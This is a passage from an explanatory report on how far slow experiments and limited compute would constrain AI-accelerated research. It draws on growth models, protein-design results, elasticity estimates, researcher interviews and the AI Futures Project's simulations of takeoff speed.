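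When σ is below 1, automating a fixed share of tasks can raise research effort only up to a limit, so the share must keep rising for the gains to continue. In Jones's formula, once machines are extremely good at their own tasks, research effort is proportional to u^(−1/(1−σ)), where u is the share of tasks that people still do. At σ = 0.5, halving u quadruples research effort, because the same people can concentrate on half as many tasks. If u halves every year, effort grows fourfold a year, which in the long run gives fast but steady exponential progress. For progress to keep accelerating, u must halve at ever shorter intervals, or machines must take over the last human task.

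This requirement is hard to meet for experiments. A robot that loads an incubator takes over a technician's task, so u falls, but the incubator was already a machine and the cells in it grow no faster. To remove the bottleneck, AI would have to make the experiment unnecessary, for example through simulation, or find a quicker one that answers the same question. It would have to do this for one kind of experiment after another, at an increasing pace.

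Davidson and colleagues calibrated their simulation to trends in AI progress, and it reaches a singularity within six years. A wait that AI cannot shorten would change that result more if each doubling of AI software efficiency needed more training runs in sequence. If each doubling needed a single four-week run, efficiency could double 13 times a year, an 8,000-fold gain. The wait would rule out the singularity but would hardly slow the approach to it. If each doubling needed ten such runs in sequence, efficiency could double fewer than eight times in six years, a gain of about 220-fold.

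### Weak links and slow acceleration

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, start from a similar feedback loop but get a much slower result. They call tasks "weak links", set σ to 0.3, and let automation spread gradually through both research and ordinary production. They base the pace of automation on American history since 1950. They estimate that in the private business sector, machines have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have, and in the computer industry, 9.5 points faster.

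| | Whole economy keeps its past pattern | Whole economy becomes like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people |

In Jones and Tonetti's draft, a measure of total feedback has to exceed 1 for growth to explode. It is 0.95 in the first case and 2.06 in the second, the computer-industry case, where the explosion still takes about 40 years. A rough single-equation version of the model gives 23 years, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the full model's slower pace to weak links.

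Most of the difference from the six-year simulation comes from the assumed pace of automation. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI has fully automated software research, whereas Jones and Tonetti assume that machines take over the remaining tasks at a pace based on past automation. Charles Jones (2026) says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth cannot accelerate much until automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

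The historical estimates are fragile. Jones and Tonetti obtained their history of automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people in private business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. They also warn that the draft's numbers may change, and a later version seems to project faster growth. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July blog post, reports growth of 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come sooner than the economists expect.

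Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which people always keep 3% of tasks with one in which machines eventually do them all. In the private-business case, the two growth paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. Growth is slow over that period because people still do a shrinking but essential set of tasks, at which they improve by only 0.5% a year.

Experiment times do not contribute to this slowness. Jones and Tonetti use the standard idea production function, which has no term for experiment times, and replace the number of researchers with research spending.

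## Protein design and computation in place of laboratory tests

AI may be able to make experiments unnecessary even when it cannot speed them up. Protein design is a good field for testing how far this works, because AI is already useful there and a laboratory can check a design within weeks.

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes. Many medicines work by binding, or attaching, to a particular protein in the body. To make a new protein that binds to such a target, a designer chooses a shape that fits the target and a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape. A supplier then makes DNA that encodes the sequence, cells use the DNA to produce the protein, and an instrument measures whether the purified protein binds.

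Times vary between laboratories, but the DNA often takes a week or two to arrive, producing and purifying the protein takes several days, and the measurement takes about a day. The examples below use three weeks for these steps combined. If people take another week to design the protein and AI takes a few minutes, each round falls from four weeks to three, a speedup of 1.33.

The steps for one protein must happen in order, because a laboratory can't measure a protein before cells have made it. But the laboratory can take many designs through the steps at once, often on plates with 96 small wells. Adding plates raises throughput without changing how long the round takes. Better methods can shorten some steps, for example by making proteins in cell extract instead of living cells.

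### OpenAI's results with GPT-6

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose AI models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed minibinders, very small proteins meant to bind to a chosen spot on a target. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 minibinders and found evidence of binding for 35, or 10.9%.

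*OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports how the 35 hits were spread across the five targets, all human proteins: 18 for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA.

GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, a specialised biology model called SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, filtered the candidates before the laboratory made any. The 10.9% is therefore the hit rate of the whole pipeline, not of GPT-6.2 alone. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The two tests used partly different targets, so the comparison is rough.

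The models did much better when they started from a known protein structure and only had to write a new sequence for it. In that task, 62% of the designs for VEGF-A bound, as did 85% of those for another protein, MDM2.

Anthropic had run a similar test in August with its own model, Claude, which chose and operated existing design programs. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that two outside companies made and tested the proteins, and that 354 of 1,320 (27%) bound. Claude found binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements.

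### What a higher hit rate saves

If each design binds with probability q, independently of the others, the number of designs needed for a 95% chance of at least one binder is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

The table applies this to a laboratory that tests one plate of 96 designs in each three-week round.

| Hit rate | Designs needed | Rounds to test them all | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 32 | 96 |
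| 1% | 299 | 4 | 12 |
| 10.9% | 26 | 1 | 3 |
| 27% | 10 | 1 | 3 |

Raising the hit rate from 1% to 10.9% saves up to nine weeks. A further rise to 27% means testing 16 fewer proteins but saves no time, because the laboratory already needed only one round. A laboratory that could run four plates at once would finish in three weeks even at a hit rate of 1%. Better design and more equipment can therefore each reduce the number of rounds to one, but after that neither saves any more time.

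The average hit rate is a poor guide to any particular target. If OpenAI divided its 322 designs evenly, each target got about 64, which gives a hit rate of 28% for IL-17A and 1.6% for TrkA. The formula then asks for ten designs for IL-17A but 192 for TrkA, or two full plates. (With only one hit, the TrkA figure could easily be wrong by a factor of several.)

Designs also do not fail independently. Anthropic asked Claude for 30 designs per target, and at a uniform hit rate of 27%, the chance of all 30 failing would be less than 1 in 10,000. Yet one of the 15 targets yielded no binder. The designs for it probably shared some flaw, so making more of the same kind would not have helped much. The designer would have to learn from the failures and try something different, which takes another round.

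### Prioritised search

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) turns this kind of reasoning into a general model of research. A researcher faces a huge number of possible designs, such as all the molecules that could be built from a set of parts. A predictive model, which might be an AI system or a scientist's intuition, gives each design a probability of success. The researcher tests the designs in order from most to least likely to succeed, and stops at the first success or when the next design is not worth the cost of a test.

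Let q₁ be the probability of success for the top design, q₂ for the next, and so on. Let c be the cost of a test as a share of the value of a success. A design is worth testing if its q is at least c. The chance that the first z tests all fail is

U(z) = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_z)

with U(0) = 1. The researcher carries out test number z only if all the earlier ones failed, so if m designs are worth testing, the expected number of tests is

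D = U(0) + U(1) + … + U(m − 1)

A better predictive model moves probability towards the top of the list, so U falls faster. For a list of the same length, the researcher is more likely to succeed and the expected search is shorter. But if better predictions make more designs worth testing, the list grows and the expected search can get longer.

For example, suppose a researcher has 20 designs that she cannot tell apart, each with a 10% chance of success, and a test costs 5% of the value of a success. All 20 are worth testing. If she stops at the first success, she can expect to run 8.8 tests and has an 88% chance of finding one. A better AI model then gives five of the designs a 30% chance, five a 6% chance and ten a 2% chance. The average is still 10%, but the last ten designs are no longer worth testing. The expected number of tests falls to 3.5, and the chance of success is still 88%.

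### Tests in batches

So far the tests have run one at a time, which would be an odd way to use a plate with 96 wells. With b designs in each round, the researcher starts a new round only if every earlier one failed, and the expected number of rounds is

R = U(0) + U(b) + U(2b) + …

continuing until the list runs out. Multiplying R by the duration of a round gives the expected time. For the 20 designs in the example and three-week rounds, the results are as follows.

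| Designs per round | Weeks, original ranking | Weeks, better ranking | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 | 10.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1 |

The better ranking is the same in every row, but it saves less time when the laboratory can test more designs together. In the last row, its only effect is to halve the number of proteins to make. Measuring AI's contribution by the fall in the number of tests would therefore overstate the speedup for any laboratory that works in batches.

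Agrawal and colleagues compare two extremes, testing one design at a time and testing a whole set at once. A researcher who tests a whole set at once pays for every test, even if the first design would have been enough, so it makes sense to choose a shorter list. In the example, the best set under the original ranking has seven designs and a 52% chance of including a success. Under the better ranking, it has five designs and an 83% chance. The wait is three weeks either way, so in this example the AI makes the round more likely to succeed but does not shorten it.

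In their model, Agrawal and colleagues also let a laboratory pay to make its tests faster, and they discount later profits. Faster tests are worth more to a laboratory that runs its tests in sequence, because it saves time on every test. They therefore expect laboratories to settle into one of two patterns, slow tests in parallel or fast tests in sequence. They suggest that better AI predictions might push laboratories towards fast tests in sequence, and point to "self-driving" laboratories, in which robots run each test and AI picks the next.

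If nobody can make the tests faster, better predictions can instead make it worthwhile to test several designs at once. Suppose each test in the example takes two years and profits are discounted at 10% a year. Testing in sequence is still more profitable with the original ranking. With the better ranking, it is more profitable to test the top five designs at once, because they will probably include a success and the delay from testing them one by one would cost more than the extra tests.

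The table leaves out a drawback of large batches. All the results arrive together, so a researcher can't revise the ranking after each failure before choosing the next test, as they could when testing in sequence. This matters most for difficult targets, where the original predictions are worst.

### Where the queue forms

If AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them, untested ideas pile up, and the bottleneck moves from thinking to testing.

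AI systems already do some scientific thinking very quickly. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse that identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin took hours to do the reading, refine hypotheses and interpret data, all non-experimental tasks that would typically take a team weeks or months.

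A growing backlog of untested ideas would show a shortage of throughput, which is a different problem from long experiments. A laboratory that tests 96 designs every three weeks averages 32 a week. If AI suggests 50 a week that are worth testing, the backlog grows by 18 a week. Running a second plate of 96 alongside the first would clear it, but each test would still take three weeks. The backlog may also do less harm than it seems to, because a laboratory that ranks its ideas well leaves the weak ones waiting.

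*Superhuman science*, an earlier model by the same three economists who wrote about prioritised search, finds that better predictions from AI can raise or lower the demand for testing, depending on the type of innovation. In their 2023 paper, they warn that the gains from AI may not appear without large investments in testing capacity.

### When simulation removes a test

A prediction replaces a physical test when researchers will take the next step without running the test, as they often will for protein shapes. Researchers used to learn a protein's shape by growing crystals of it and studying them with X-rays, which could take months or longer. ESMFold2, from the research organisation Biohub, predicts the shapes of proteins and of groups of proteins joined together. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* describes a designed protein whose predicted shape differed from the one measured in a crystal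 by about 1.2 ångströms, roughly the width of an atom. A designer who needs the shape only to plan the next step can skip growing the crystal.

This ability still depends on specialised models. Faisal reports that OpenAI's best internal model scored 0.38 on average when predicting whole structures from sequences alone, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. ESMFold2 scored 0.93.

Binding is harder to predict. All 322 designs in OpenAI's main test had passed the computer filters, but 287 of them showed no evidence of binding. Anyone who had trusted the filters and skipped the laboratory would have been wrong about nine times out of ten. Computation replaced the laboratory test only for the designs that the filters rejected, which nobody made, and some of those might have bound. Rejecting designs on a computer reduces the number of wells needed but does not shorten the three weeks that each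 plate takes.

A filter that is often wrong can still save a whole round of testing. Suppose a laboratory first tests designs for binding and then tests the binders in living cells, and each test takes three weeks. With 26 designs and a hit rate of 10.9%, it could skip the binding test and try all 26 in cells. There is a 95% chance that at least one of them binds, so skipping the binding test usually saves three weeks, but the laboratory has to run 26 cell tests instead of about three.

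Here a higher hit rate does save time, even though one plate was already enough. At a 27% hit rate the laboratory would have to carry only ten untested designs forward, compared with 299 at 1%. If the second test used mice instead of cells, the laboratory might be able to afford ten designs but not 299. The method works only if the laboratory can set up the second test without knowing the result of the first, so it fails if the next step is to improve whichever protein bound best.

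Binding is also an early step in developing a medicine. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no figures for the proteins' binding strength, potency or toxicity. A drug developer needs all three, and good scores in computer-based evaluations do not provide them. In 2025, OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* called such evaluations of protein models "often of limited value", because it was unclear whether better scores meant more useful proteins.

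Researchers need to compare a simulation's predictions with real results in many cases before they can trust it in place of a test. They could check predicted protein shapes against decades of measured structures. They have far fewer results on how a new kind of drug affects patients over two years, and each new comparison takes two years to produce.

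## Estimates of how far AI labour can replace experiment compute

Experiments in AI research are computations. To test an idea for a better training method, a researcher trains a model with it and checks whether the model improves. Most modellers therefore ignore how long an experiment takes and treat experiment compute as the scarce input. In their models, the speed of research depends on how well extra AI labour can make up for limited compute.

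### Explosions with a fixed supply of compute

Whitfill and Wu put F, the mixture of compute and labour from the first section, into the idea production function:

dA/dt = θ A^(1−β) F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, K is experiment compute, L is cognitive labour and θ sets the scale. (The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the same mixture in its simulations.) Once AI can do everything a human researcher does, labour becomes

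L = H + A K_inf / c

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the computing power that runs AI researchers, and c sets how much of it each one needs. Whitfill and Wu hold H and both kinds of compute constant, to see whether better software alone could set off an intelligence explosion. The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between experiment compute and labour:

- If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r, the returns to research, to exceed 1, just as if thinking were the only input.
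- If σ is exactly 1, it requires (1 − γ) × r to exceed 1, where γ is the weight on compute.
- If σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, so an explosion requires β to be below 0, which would mean that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any AI.

The table shows how fast software improves at each level of efficiency, relative to its initial growth rate. It uses λ = 1 and β = 0.7, so r is 1.43. Compute and labour have equal weight and both start at 1, and AI does all the cognitive labour.

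| Software efficiency | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 100 times | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 times | 0.003 | 0.16 | 4.0 |

An explosion occurs only in the last column, and even there progress slows at first. It doesn't return to its starting rate until software is nearly 40 times as efficient.

The middle case is also demanding. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that about two thirds of AI companies' research spending goes on compute. In a competitive market that share would equal γ, so holding compute fixed would cut the returns to research, r, to a third. One of their estimates of r, 0.96, is based on growth at OpenAI, where compute rose about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, while language-model training became three times as efficient each year. With compute fixed, that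 estimate falls to 0.32. Their other estimates are higher, but all of them fall below 1 when divided by three.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI (2016 to 2024), DeepMind (2014 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and the Chinese company DeepSeek (2023 and 2024). They assumed that each company does its research as cheaply as it can. In that case

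ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage of a researcher and p is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose researchers become ten times as expensive relative to compute. At σ = 0.5 a company responds by using 3.2 times as much compute per researcher, so it spends less on compute relative to wages than before. At σ = 2 it uses 100 times as much, and its compute bill grows tenfold relative to its wage bill. The slope of a line through the companies' data is therefore an estimate of σ.

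This gave 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. But the calculation treats a unit of compute as equally useful in any year. As the best models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

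E = x K / K_train

K_train is the compute used to train the company's models, and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

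The two versions interpret the same budgets differently. Over the period, companies shifted their spending from wages towards compute. One version uses the price of compute, which fell relative to wages, so the shift implies that companies were substituting compute for labour. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Spending a larger share on experiments as they became more expensive implies that companies had trouble replacing them with labour.

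| Data | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results of these checks qualitatively similar. That is true of the right-hand column, but the 0.89 estimate is below the threshold of 1, while the rest of its column is above it. With equal weights, a value of 0.89 would cap research effort at roughly 300 times its starting level. However, the estimate is only about one standard error below 1, and at 1 there is no cap.

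One reason to prefer the second version is that allowing for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which should hardly have happened if raw compute were the right input. However, its data are weaker. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it to a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, so the estimate depends entirely on how headcount changed as prices and training runs changed.

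The ratio of experiment to training compute may be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That would make the ratio nine to one instead of one to three, although the two figures may define research compute differently. Being wrong by the same factor every year would not affect σ, because it would only change the constant. A ratio that drifted over the decade could distort both estimates.

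Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They would like AI companies to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure how much progress each team makes. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

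Until somebody collects such data, modellers have to borrow a value or leave experiment compute out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) borrows its elasticity between research tasks, 0.61, from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy, and counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. An explosion occurs in 49% of its simulations. Adding a fixed supply of experiment compute, with equal weight and the same elasticity, would cap research effort at about three times its starting level and rule out an explosion.

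### Davidson's case against a hard bottleneck

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that compute would limit research much less than estimates of σ from other industries imply. In his analysis, each value of σ sets a ceiling on the speed of software progress. Economists' estimates for other industries imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times the present speed, and a σ of 0.7, estimated for American manufacturing, gives about 6. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30, which leaves a σ between about 0.83 and 1.

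The table compares these ceilings with the effect of a specific increase in labour. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagine replacing each researcher with 30 AI copies that think 30 times faster than a person. They apply a parallelization exponent of 0.6 to the number of copies but not to their speed, so effective labour rises 231-fold. They also set σ to 1 and weight compute and labour equally, which produces the speedup of 15 in the last row. The other rows repeat the calculation with lower values of σ.

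| σ | Speedup from 30 copies at 30 times the speed | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.3 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 7.5 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 10.5 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 15 | none |

Within Davidson's preferred range, the choice of σ changes the speedup by a factor of two at this stage. It matters far more once AI labour has grown another thousandfold.

Davidson and Houlden use surveys and lists of specific improvements as well as this formula, and settle on an initial speedup between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. In their simulations, which hold compute fixed, software improvements have about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of AI progress in less than one year.

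Davidson argues for a high σ partly because the economic estimates may not apply to an intelligence explosion. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become faster and more capable as well as more numerous. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around their most abundant input. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks.

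The other reasons are specific to AI research. Abundant AI labour could test ideas in smaller runs and extrapolate the results, design each experiment better and stop unpromising ones early. It could also work on improvements that need little compute, such as the software wrapped around a finished model. Few of these methods have a counterpart in a washing-machine factory. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed for a model of a given ability, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments on such models. The number of experiments would then grow with the number of AI researchers, even if the company bought no more chips.

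A sceptic can answer that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, and that better algorithms do not increase this number if the company uses them to build more capable models with the same compute. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has shrunk over the past decade because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Davidson sees no sign that it did.

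This is a good reply, but nobody has measured algorithmic progress well enough to be sure. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, and they call the evidence for steady progress quite weak. Some evidence also weighs against relying on small runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, have been worth a factor of 2.5 a year at the frontier but only 1.5 at small scale. If the best ideas show most of their benefit in large models, researchers who test them in small ones may discard them.

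Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. Davidson defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

### A forecast in which only compute counts

At the opposite extreme, a model can leave labour out of research altogether. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replace F with experiment compute:

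dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Here E is experiment compute itself, not the number of experiments. This amounts to setting σ to 0 in a world that already has more researchers than its experiments can occupy. Extra thinking then cannot speed up progress, which rules out a software-only explosion by assumption.

They use the equation to forecast AI time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. In the model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. OpenAI's spending projections imply slower growth in compute from about 2028. On that path, AI reaches a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If AI must succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

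Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this with two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share their algorithms but differ in training compute, and their time horizons rose with compute roughly as the theory requires. This tests how training compute affects a finished model, not whether researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Past trends cannot settle that question either. Whitfill and colleagues show that if labour and compute grow at similar rates, a forecasting model with both inputs gives the same forecast as theirs.

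The trend has changed since they fitted it. They used a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025. Tadepalli reports that on an updated set of tasks the doubling time was 196 days over those years, but 131 days from 2023 onwards. The compute-only model can explain this only if compute also grew considerably faster after 2023.

### Interviews with AI researchers

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five people who run AI experiments, all current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers described the scenario that Davidson and Houlden later adopted, in which there are 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times faster, and compute for experiments keeps growing at its recent pace.

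Most of the five researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. They still expected AI progress to be between 2 and 20 times faster, but were very uncertain. Davidson and Houlden calculate a geometric mean of 5 from these answers. When the researchers estimated the gains from different sources separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the mean was 14. The two figures may differ because people overlook some gains when they answer the general question, or count the same gain twice when they go through a list.

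The researchers' views on Davidson's proposals were mixed. Small experiments are limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code, so fast AI programmers could run many more of them. But one researcher warned that some methods work only in large models. For example, training on human feedback works for GPT-4 but might do nothing for GPT-2, so someone who tested it only on GPT-2 might have rejected one of the field's most useful techniques.

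They also disagreed about how much AI could gain by choosing experiments better. One thought that many people already do this well and that noise in the results limits how much anyone could improve. Another suggested that a few experiments account for most of the value, and that AI might pick more of those.

A larger study found less agreement that compute is a limiting factor. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews, and data in five. Some participants saw compute limits as an engineering problem that further scaling would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. The questions were open-ended, so the other 14 participants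 may not have thought to mention compute. Field and colleagues did not ask how much faster research would go, so their results cannot narrow the range of 2 to 20.

### More chips and shorter experiments

The five researchers in Forethought's interviews discussed both how long experiments take to run and the backlog of experiments. More chips will clear a backlog. Twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments, but they halve the time a single experiment takes only if they can split its computation between them.

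Training a model takes many steps, each starting from the model the previous step produced. Chips can share the work within a step, but they can't begin the next step early, and they lose some time passing results to one another. Suppose a training run takes 28 days, with 24 days of work that extra chips can share and four days of work that they can't. Doubling the chips shortens the run to 16 days, and using ten times the original number shortens it to 6.4 days, but adding more chips can't bring it below four days.

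The formula for F doesn't account for whether extra chips can shorten an experiment, because K measures only how much computing a company can do in a week. In the ten-round project described earlier, each round ends with a four-week experiment. Suppose each experiment uses 1,000 chips, and the company buys 3,000 more. If the computation divides perfectly across the chips, each experiment takes one week, and the project takes ten weeks if thinking is instant. If the computation can't be divided at all, the project still takes 40 weeks, and the new chips can only run other experiments at the same time. K rises fourfold in both cases, so F rises by the same amount.

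A company with a fixed number of chips can also finish each experiment sooner by running fewer at once. It might run four experiments side by side for four weeks, or give all its chips to each one in turn and finish one a week. If the computation divides perfectly across chips, both approaches complete four experiments in four weeks, but the second lets researchers learn from each result before starting the next experiment. A model can then treat total compute as the only limit. The harder the computation is to divide, the more the length of a single run matters.

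Smaller experiments help with both problems, since they use less compute and usually finish sooner. If two-day runs could answer the same questions as the four-week ones, the ten-round project would take 20 days with instant thinking. Davidson's argument for small experiments therefore also supports shorter ones, but an idea that works only at full scale needs a full-scale test, and the largest training runs take months.

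## The AI Futures Project's simulations of experiments and experiment throughput

Growth models treat research as a continuous flow, without individual experiments that start and finish. The AI Futures Project has built one model that simulates individual experiments and a later, much larger one that again treats research as a flow. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, worked on both.

### Simulating one experiment at a time

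Lifland coded the earlier model in 2024. *Pseudocode for the model*, an unfinished outline of the program, describes an AI company with ten research teams and a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each experiment has its own random values for how long its stages take and for how much it would improve the company's algorithms. The total time for one experiment, in weeks, is

design + software design + programming + (M × run time) + analysis

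M is a monitoring factor that starts at 1 and falls as AI improves, presumably because someone who watches a run closely can stop it once the answer is clear.

Whenever a team finishes a piece of work, the program goes through these steps:

1. If one of the team's experiments has finished running, the team analyses it. The efficiency of the company's algorithms then rises by that experiment's multiplier, for instance 1.01.
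2. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which counts them as if they were extra chips. From a schedule that Lifland set by hand, the program works out how much faster AI now makes each stage. Run time has no entry in the schedule, so it shrinks only through M.
3. If nothing is waiting for analysis, all the team's experiments are running and there are fewer than three of them, the team picks another and starts designing it.
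4. The company's stock of chips grows in the meantime. This also raises effective compute, so the stages speed up a little even without new discoveries.

How well a team picks experiments depends on its research taste, which is its skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. A team with taste T picks the best of T random experiments from the pool, so a team with T = 1 picks at random. On average, the chosen experiment ranks at the 90th percentile of the pool when T = 9 and at the 99th when T = 99.

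Suppose an experiment needs one week of design, one of software design, three of programming, four to run and one for analysis. The table shows the effect of AI speeding up the team's six weeks of work, first with the full four-week run and then with monitoring that cuts the run to two weeks.

| Speed of the team's work | Weeks, full run | Speedup | Weeks, run halved | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
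| As before | 10 | 1 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 2 times | 7 | 1.43 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 times | 4.6 | 2.17 | 2.6 | 3.85 |
| 100 times | 4.06 | 2.46 | 2.06 | 4.85 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |

With the full run, waiting takes up 40% of the time at the start and 87% once the team works ten times faster. After that, working even faster hardly helps, but better monitoring could still double the speedup.

When the team works faster, throughput increases more than the speed of a single experiment does. At the original pace, the team always has other work to do while an experiment runs, so it finishes one every six weeks. If it works ten times faster, it runs three experiments at once and finishes one about every 1.5 weeks, a 3.9-fold increase. With instant work the increase is 4.5-fold, and the limit of three simultaneous experiments prevents a larger one. The simulations use this limit in place of a compute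 budget, so extra chips don't let a team run a fourth experiment at the same time. Lifland noted that the limit should probably rise over time.

One weakness of the simulation that matters for waiting times is that teams rank experiments by the improvement they bring per week of the team's own work, and ignore run time. An experiment that runs for two days and one that runs for four months rank equally if they need the same work and bring the same gain. This matters little while people do the work slowly, but once AI does it in hours, a sensible team would favour short runs. Lifland knew of the problem, but had found that simply adding run time to the ranking made things worse.

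The other weakness is that no experiment depends on another's result. A team can start any of the 10,000 experiments at any time, so a chain like the ten-round project cannot occur. Without the limit of three, a company with instant labour could run all of them at once and finish when the longest one ended.

### The takeoff forecast for AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) mention the simulation only in an appendix to *Takeoff Forecast*, the scenario's companion forecast of takeoff speed. They say the approach has promise but that they have not found time to explore it in detail. They based the forecast's speedups on guesses and small surveys instead.

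They expected about a year to pass between a superhuman coder, an AI that outdoes the best human programmers and works much faster, and superintelligence. Their estimate of how much the coder would speed up research allows for waiting. Coding might become 100 times faster, they reasoned, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to do next. They then listed ways in which abundant programming could get more out of the same chips:

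| Effect | Guessed speedup |
|---|---|
| Moving chips to the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Fewer bugs, earlier stopping, better use of chips | 1.2 to 2 |
| Experiments that test more at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that all copies of the AI share | 0.8 to 1 |

Together these gave 5.8, which they lowered to 5. The largest item depends on the assumption that a team could work about five times faster with all of the company's chips than with a fifth of them. That is plausible only if the team's experiments divide well across chips or the team has many independent experiments to run.

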